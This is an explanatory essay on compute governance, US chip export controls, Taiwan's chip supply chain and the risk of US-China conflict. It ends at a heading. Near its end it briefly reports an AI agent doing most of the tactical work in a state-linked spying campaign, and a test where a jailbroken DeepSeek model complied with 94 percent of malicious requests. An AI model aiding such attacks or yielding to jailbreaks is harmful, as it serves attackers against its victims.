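# Compute governance and the risk of US-China conflict over advanced chips and Taiwan

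## Why AI depends on a few chips and on Taiwan

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, largely in Taiwan. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as its territory. The United States sells Taiwan weapons, and since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to the most capable AI chips and to the machines that make them.

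"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, measured in operations or in chips of a given performance. Compute governance is the steering of AI development by monitoring, restricting or allocating that power. The American export controls are one form of it, and a verified agreement between governments to limit or report their chips would be another. Scholars and officials disagree about whether the controls make a war over Taiwan, or a dangerous race in AI, more or less likely. To follow their disagreement, it helps to know why AI needs so many chips and why the chips come from so few places.

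### Training and running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the network text or images, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words.

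As a rule of thumb, training an AI model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so training the model would take about 475 years on one chip and about nine days on 20,000.

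Developers keep buying more chips because training with more compute has produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending on bigger clusters. The spending is based on "scaling laws", regularities measured across many training runs, which show that a model's prediction error falls as a power law when compute, data and parameters grow. Each further cut of, say, ten percent in the error therefore requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. The laws predict average error well but particular skills badly, which is one reason new models still surprise their developers.

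Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per use than training it. A few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy. But popular services run very many copies, so inference takes up most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of its share of 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business, 80 to 90 percent from Nvidia and 60 percent from Google. These company figures date from 2022 or earlier, and the exact split has surely changed. Inference's share matters to the debate over chip controls because a country short of chips can not only train fewer large models but also run fewer copies of any model, including one it downloaded for free.

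### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, all of which are hard for governments to control. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy it almost for free, and the copies remain if the original is taken down. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Trained models are also hard to control because their parameters are stored in files that an employee can leak or a hacker can steal. Chips are easier to control because a chip can be in only one country at a time, and the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else.

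Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties of compute. It is *detectable* because large clusters use a lot of power. The 20,000 chips in the example above would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also *excludable* because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, as a cloud company does when it cuts off a customer.

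Compute is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on this when it required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The American chip controls also set their limits partly by a chip's measured speed. Compute also comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. The clearest example is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

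The paper has 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI when it was published, and they disagree about which policies would be desirable. They also acknowledge several limits to governing AI through chips. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what it computes, and a determined state could build underground at extra cost. As algorithms improve, the same capability takes fewer operations, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Some narrow models with dangerous uses, in biology for instance, need little compute. Control over chips also weakens once a model exists, and is weakest after someone has copied its parameters.

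The four properties also differ in durability. Detectability will last as long as frontier AI requires large clusters, because these give off heat and fill buildings. The concentration of suppliers may not last as long, because it is an accident of industrial history that several governments are spending heavily to undo.

### One chip, from design software to data centre

A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain controlled by one or a few suppliers that cannot easily be replaced. An AI chip passes through several chokepoints before it reaches a data centre.

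Engineers design a chip by laying out tens of billions of transistors with specialised software. Most of this software comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but works mainly from the United States. Nvidia, also American, is the leading designer of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90 percent, based on sources from 2021 to 2023. Competition among designers has grown since, but it has done little to spread out the manufacturing. AMD sells a rival system called Helios, and OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, OpenAI turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, and Helios depends on several Taiwanese suppliers.

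Next comes lithography, the printing of the design onto a silicon wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which ASML's machines produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin; mirrors then project the pattern onto the wafer. ASML's share of this market is 100 percent. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chipmakers can reach fairly advanced designs with the older deep-ultraviolet machines, as China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, did with a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones in 2023, but the extra printing steps cost time and spoil more chips. (Labels such as "7 nanometre" once described the size of features on the chip. They now only mark generations, the smaller number being the newer.)

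Taiwan dominates fabrication, the hundreds of steps that turn a printed wafer into working circuits. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue, ahead of South Korea's Samsung with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). China's three largest foundries together held about 8.5 percent, down from 9.7 percent in 2022, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Selling more expensive chips raises a foundry's revenue share, and China has expanded mostly in older chips, so the decline is a poor measure of how many AI chips China can make.

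The relevant market for AI is leading-edge chips, and writers usually put Taiwan's share of it at more than 90 percent. *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, Schell, Diamond and Ellis's introduction to a 2023 Hoover Institution and Asia Society study, uses that figure, as does *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times from the spring of 2026. The figure calls for some caution because Sastry and colleagues trace a similar number, about 90 percent for TSMC at 10 nanometres and below, to 2020, and because "leading edge" has no fixed meaning. Schell and colleagues apply the term to chips below 16 nanometres.

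TSMC's share of advanced chip production has also begun to differ from Taiwan's. The company's first Arizona plant started commercial production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and it plans mass production of 3-nanometre chips at a second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* (2026), which relays the Taipei Times. It is safer to say that Taiwan makes the great majority of advanced chips than to give an exact percentage.

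The processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that data travels a very short distance over many wires. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent (the figures are rounded). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix: *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from this memory in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. The ranking hardly matters for chip policy, because both companies are South Korean and their joint share rose from 79 to 83 percent in the year to the second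 quarter of 2026. China's CXMT has reached 10 percent of the general market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but Counterpoint's table for high-bandwidth memory lists no Chinese firm.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan, and Taiwanese specialists such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering also do some of it. According to the Straits Times column, even chips made in the United States go to Taiwan for this step. Customers of a plant in Arizona therefore still depend on Taiwan until packaging moves as well.

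Taiwanese firms such as Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec then supply parts of the finished systems. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 150 partners in Taiwan that Nvidia relies on for its latest platform, Vera Rubin. The finished systems go into data centres. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate the rental of computing power outside China.

No country controls this whole chain. The United States leads in design and cloud computing, the Netherlands in lithography, South Korea in memory, and Taiwan in fabrication and packaging. American restrictions on China therefore depend on what companies in allied countries do, and American AI depends on factories within range of Chinese missiles.

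### Taiwan's status

Taiwan has 23 million people and lies about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. Japan ruled it from 1895 to 1945, when the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over. In 1949 the Republic's government lost the civil war to the Communists and retreated to the island. It has governed Taiwan ever since, as a democracy since the 1990s, and the Communists' People's Republic of China has never governed it.

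Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China and that its future is an internal matter. It says it prefers peaceful unification, but its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out. Chinese leaders have offered the island "one country, two systems", the arrangement they gave Hong Kong in 1997. Schell and colleagues note that few Taiwanese trust that offer after the crackdown in Hong Kong, and that an overwhelming majority prefer the status quo. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

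Under its "one China" policy, the United States has recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China since 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese view that Taiwan belongs to China but does not endorse it. It has no embassy in Taipei and conducts relations with Taiwan through a nominally private institute.

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in the same year, which provides for the sale of defensive arms to Taiwan and calls for the United States to maintain its capacity to resist coercion against the island. The Act treats as a grave concern any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, "including by boycotts or embargoes". It does not commit American forces to defend Taiwan.

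That gap is called strategic ambiguity. Washington does not commit to defending Taiwan or to staying out. It hopes that Beijing will fear intervention and that Taipei will be too unsure of American help to declare independence. President Biden said several times that he would send forces, and each time his staff said the policy had not changed.

China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, and the Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. On this view, the new factor is that Washington's deliberately vague commitment to Taiwan now covers the main source of a critical industry's hardware. Whether Taiwan's chips also work as a "silicon shield" that protects it from attack is a separate dispute.

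### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

"War over Taiwan" can refer to different events. In a *quarantine*, China would restrict part of the island's shipping and present this as law enforcement. Its coast guard might order cargo ships to file customs papers with Beijing, board some and turn a few back, while most trade continued. China would not declare war and might not fire a shot. Taiwan and the United States would have to either accept the inspections, and in effect concede some Chinese authority over the island, or challenge them with warships and look like the side that escalated. Strategic ambiguity is weakest here because it leaves open how Washington would respond to such a small step.

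In a *blockade*, the Chinese military would close Taiwan's ports and airspace by force or the threat of it. International law treats a blockade as an act of war. Warships enforced President Kennedy's naval cordon around Cuba in 1962, but he called it a "quarantine" because "blockade" implied war.

An *invasion* would mean landing troops across the strait to occupy the island. It is the hardest of the three to carry out and to reverse. American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China's leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification, according to the Straits Times column. That assessment is about invasion, so it gives no reassurance about a quarantine or a blockade. Other countries could also join the fighting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's own survival, which is the legal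 condition for Japanese forces to join in.

People disagree about whether restricting China's compute raises the risk of war. The restrictions might give Beijing a reason to act before it falls further behind, or leave it with less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stop. They might also make an attack less attractive by keeping China's military weaker. People also disagree about whether control over compute can support a safety framework in which the United States and China both accept limits on dangerous AI and can check each other's compliance. Using chips to gain an advantage over a rival might destroy the trust that such a framework would need.

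## How the American chip controls work and how they have changed

The American chip controls require sellers to apply for a US government licence and seldom forbid a sale outright, but the government has announced that it will normally refuse licences for the best AI chips bound for China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the present policy to 2018 and describes its aims as stopping China from obtaining or making advanced chips and curbing its access to the computing and AI that depend on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Its official reason for the controls is China's military modernisation, as stated in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

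### Lists, licences and factories abroad

The Bureau assigns every sensitive product a code on its Commerce Control List. AI chips come under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. A company that wants to ship a listed product looks up its code, checks whether the destination requires a licence, and applies if it does. The Bureau then reviews the application under a policy it has already published. A "presumption of denial" means it will refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. "Case-by-case review" means it starts with no leaning either way.

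For chip exports, the regulations place China in Country Group D:5, a group of 22 countries under American arms embargoes that also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules depend on who owns a company as well as where it is, so a company in Malaysia with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese. The Bureau can change the rules overnight because Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect.

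A second instrument, the Entity List, restricts sales to named companies. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which companies are on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. Anyone who sells to a listed company needs a licence, often for every product under American jurisdiction. In September 2025 the Bureau extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the extension six weeks later, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Until then, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries do not automatically face the same restrictions.

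Most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so American rules would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving American ports. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, foreign goods also fall under American jurisdiction if American parts make up at least 25 percent of their value (10 percent for sanctioned destinations). The *foreign direct product rule* extends that jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad directly with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

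Suppose that a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The designers have probably used software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC etches and coats the wafers partly with American machines. The chip never enters the United States, but it is the direct product of American tools, so TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it if it is fast enough to fall under 3A090. TSMC complies because it could not replace the American machines if Washington cut it off. For some companies on the Entity List, the Bureau goes further and adds a footnote to the entry, which means that foundries anywhere need a licence to send them chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes this requirement for two Chinese chip designers that the Bureau listed in October 2023.

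Washington has less control over the machines that make chips, because the most important ones are Dutch or Japanese. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China since 2019. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and that September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) in October. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the rule's additions appear to be an attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch controls.

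In December 2024 the Bureau claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American-origin chip, and told exporters to presume that all of them do. This covers virtually all the chipmaking equipment in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The Bureau exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, but did not exempt South Korea. The controls on machines therefore still depend on Dutch and Japanese consent, although the United States claims jurisdiction unilaterally. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 names to the Entity List.

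### How the rules measure a chip

In October 2022 the Bureau set two thresholds for advanced AI chips, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The thresholds were a processing score of 4,800 on the scale now called total processing performance (TPP) and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second in the links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second.

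A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. It replaced link speed with *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density measure, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining many small chips, each below the TPP limit.

The October 2023 thresholds form two classes:

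- **3A090.a**, the most powerful data-centre chips: TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b**, weaker chips that could still train large models: TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

The regulations define TPP as twice the number of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved. Chipmakers already count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the doubling is built into the speeds that they publish. That leaves a simple formula:

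TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The formula multiplies speed by bit length because a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the product is the same for both. The rules also require the "dense" speed. Chipmakers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

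296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 is built on a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, and the dense figure is half of that:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

On a die of the same size, the density is about 19.4.

| | H20 | H200 | October 2023 thresholds | January 2026 ceiling for case-by-case review |
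|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 4,800 for class a; 2,400 or 1,600 if density is high enough | below 21,000 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 5.92 for class a; 3.2 or 1.6 for class b | none |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | none | below 6,500 |

The H20's TPP was 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the class b threshold of 2,400. At 2,400 it would have needed a licence, because its density was well above 1.6. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main 2023 threshold but well under the 2026 ceiling. Officials appear to have set that ceiling to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the 2026 rule names as an example, falls under it at about 20,900, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it at about 36,000.

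TPP also doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth. A model generating an answer has to fetch its parameters again for each new token, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. The H20 is therefore poor for training but rather good for inference, and a rule based on TPP alone leaves it unrestricted.

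### From worldwide caps to paid exceptions

The Biden administration's last large measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Eighteen close allies got generous exceptions, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and embargoed countries remained barred. The rule also put the parameters of the most advanced AI models under export control for the first time.

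Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule had put several friendly countries in the second tier. The older controls on China stayed in place. The Bureau also issued guidance that training a model for a Chinese company on rented chips could be a warning sign of military or weapons use, and that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American rules.

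By then the administration had already tightened one control. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. It did this without changing the thresholds, by using its power to impose a licence requirement through direct notice to a company. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and orders. In July the government reversed course and promised licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China.

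Lawyers immediately questioned that arrangement, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the US government had not yet published a regulation to implement the payment. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The same day, the Justice Department announced a case against people accused of smuggling the H200 (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025).

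The legal terms followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, it replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- The exports must not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
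- The total TPP of the model exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. If they have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 may go to China.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user may receive the chips or get remote access to them.
- The applicant must describe how the buyer screens its customers, and must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other jurisdictions.
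- An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment in the United States before export.

The government collects the money through a tariff, not through the rule itself. Trump proclaimed the tariff the day before the rule took effect. It charges 25 percent on imports of chips in this class unless they are for use in the United States. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and the testing has to happen there, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer has to pass through American customs, where the tariff is due. At least formally, this avoids the ban on export taxes. It also gives the US Treasury a direct financial interest in the sale of chips that the government still classes as a security risk.

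Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the shipments that Washington had allowed by November as limited.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

All these measures controlled where a chip went. A Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia's best processors in a data centre in Malaysia, since the chips never entered China and a non-Chinese company owned them. The Bureau had advised that supplying computing power was a service its regulations did not cover.

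On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Under its terms, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists as scheduled for 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), written on 1 December, confirms 19 November as the effective date. Accounts of the rule's date differ because they confuse its release with its legal effect, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the release itself on 15 November.

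Under the rule, anyone who ships advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs a licence, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive the chips without a licence if the supplier files a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

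The other part applies to data centres in every country outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H200s. The threshold is low for frontier work. The training run described earlier, which takes nine days on 20,000 chips, would take seven to eight months on 760. WilmerHale notes that the abandoned diffusion rule had an exemption for small orders that let companies ship more than twice as much without a licence.

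Several provisions aim to prevent evasion. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the controls by splitting a Chinese customer's work between sites. The controls also cover renting to a non-Chinese firm that trains models for a Chinese one. If an operator begins such a service with chips it already has, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. The exporter must also find out whether the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. WilmerHale reads the rule to mean that if the data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter is presumed to have known of the forbidden use.

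One notable exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content. According to WilmerHale, the data-centre control has no exception for American operators, and the American exemption covers only shipments to the five named countries. Early press reports had suggested an exception for American-run data centres that block Chinese users. Operators that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

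The Bureau also tightened the requirements for foundries. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that an advanced chip ordered by an outside designer is a controlled AI chip unless certain conditions show otherwise. The new rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption and requires a licence for any destination when the designer of such a chip is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that designers in Israel can no longer qualify as authorised. The new rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which the government had stopped defending a year and a half earlier.

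The rule's weak point is its legal authority. The statute covers exports of goods, software and technology, and a Malaysian company that lets a Chinese customer log in to its servers has arguably exported none of these. The Bureau had lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act that would give it authority over such access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. The firm doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the rule, and a data centre that loses Chinese business has a reason to challenge the rule in court.

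The midterm elections of November 2026 left the bill little time. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must start again. Their best chance is to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported in late November that export-control bills with support from both parties, none of which was yet law, were on course to be attached to it.

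### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

Violating the export-control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors have brought several cases. In one, described by Arnold & Porter, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors accuse two other businessmen of related offences, including using relabelled chips and false shipping papers, but no court had tested those charges when they were announced. By November 2026 the government had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

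Criminal cases take years and require proof of intent. The Entity List is supposed to be faster because the committee only has to judge that a company poses a risk. Its use against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, was slow. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce began investigating possible violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company, and Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

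The government did not list Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it and after two weeks of news coverage and pressure from Congress. It listed six connected companies on the same day, including a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

None of this establishes that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The joint statement announces no charges. The listing refers to a "significant risk" of diversion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, but doesn't name the products or the recipients. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba calls its subsidiary's listing "erroneous" and says it will fight it. The Bureau's earlier advice also treated renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers differently from shipping chips to China, so part of the case may depend on which of the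 two happened.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told reporters that the listing lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods. If he is right, the listing might not cover chips made in Taiwan. The Bureau disagrees and says that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chips were made.

The delay may have come from the difficulty of gathering evidence, since agents can inspect a foreign data centre only if the host government lets them in. It may also have been diplomatic. The Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the Megaspeed group were the first additions of any kind to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 other companies that officials had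 flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, because it wanted to avoid a new quarrel with Beijing.

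## The case for denying China advanced chips

Chip controls have supporters in both American parties and in part of the AI industry. When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the New York Times "This decision is nuts" (Phillips-Robins, 2025, *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*). On the same day, Smith (2025), in *Don’t Feed the Beast*, called the sale "a colossal mistake" and pointed to the conservative Heritage Foundation's support for the controls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, likened it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to profit from the restrictions he advocates.

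Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that advanced AI will bring large military and economic advantages, and that nobody can build or run it without a great many chips. The United States and its allies control the supply of those chips, they say, and China won't be able to replace it for years. They also think an American lead is safer for the world than parity or a Chinese lead.

### From chips to power

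Amodei expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, that this would be like adding ten million people, each as good as a Nobel laureate in every field. They would speed up science and the economy, and could also control drone swarms or analyse intelligence.

That is a forecast, but supporters also point to cyberattacks that have already happened. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee about a spying campaign against about 30 organisations that Anthropic, where he heads national security, attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An AI agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. The case is good evidence that AI helps attackers but weak evidence for chip controls, because the agent was Anthropic's own Claude Code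 and the attackers needed no advanced chips of their own. A better example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing would have had first use of it.

Chips matter so much to this argument because the United States has few other advantages over China. Chhabra concedes that China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024 and trains far more scientists and engineers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire says he thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs except hardware. Premier Li Qiang and the head of DeepSeek have both named the lack of American chips as a constraint. Tencent's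 president said the November 2026 rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives who want the chips have a reason to complain, but so many of them probably wouldn't if the chips didn't matter.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei disputes the idea that good engineering can make up for missing chips, which DeepSeek's cheap and capable models seemed to support in the winter of 2024–25. He argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling, by his guess about fourfold a year, and that developers spend the savings on training smarter models. If both sides learn a method that doubles what every chip can do, the side with ten times the chips still has ten times the computing power. Finding such methods also takes chips. Phillips-Robins notes that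 OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research.

The case for denial depends on whether Washington can withhold the chips. Amodei did not expect export controls to stop a few tens of thousands of chips from reaching China. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that the most advanced AI will require millions of chips. The cases since then fall uncomfortably between his two figures. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion of chips, though nobody has shown that those went to China.

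The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that China would make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Huawei didn't plan to match the H200, a chip from 2024, before the end of 2027. Amodei grants that China will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considers this almost irrelevant because he expects the decisive period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The case probably depends most on this assumption about timing. If transformative AI arrives in 2040 instead, the controls will have produced a lead too early and given China a strong reason to build its own industry.

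Some prefer an American lead in AI partly because China is a dictatorship. Dictatorships have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic fears that AI could remove that limit. Amodei adds that China could become more powerful than the United States even if their AI were equally capable, because it could put more talent and money into military uses and has a larger industrial base.

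The rest of the argument is about safety. In a close race, developers have less time to test their models, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful, and reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show weaker protection against misuse, but Chinese developers might become more careful if they were in the lead and had more to lose.

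### Three goals

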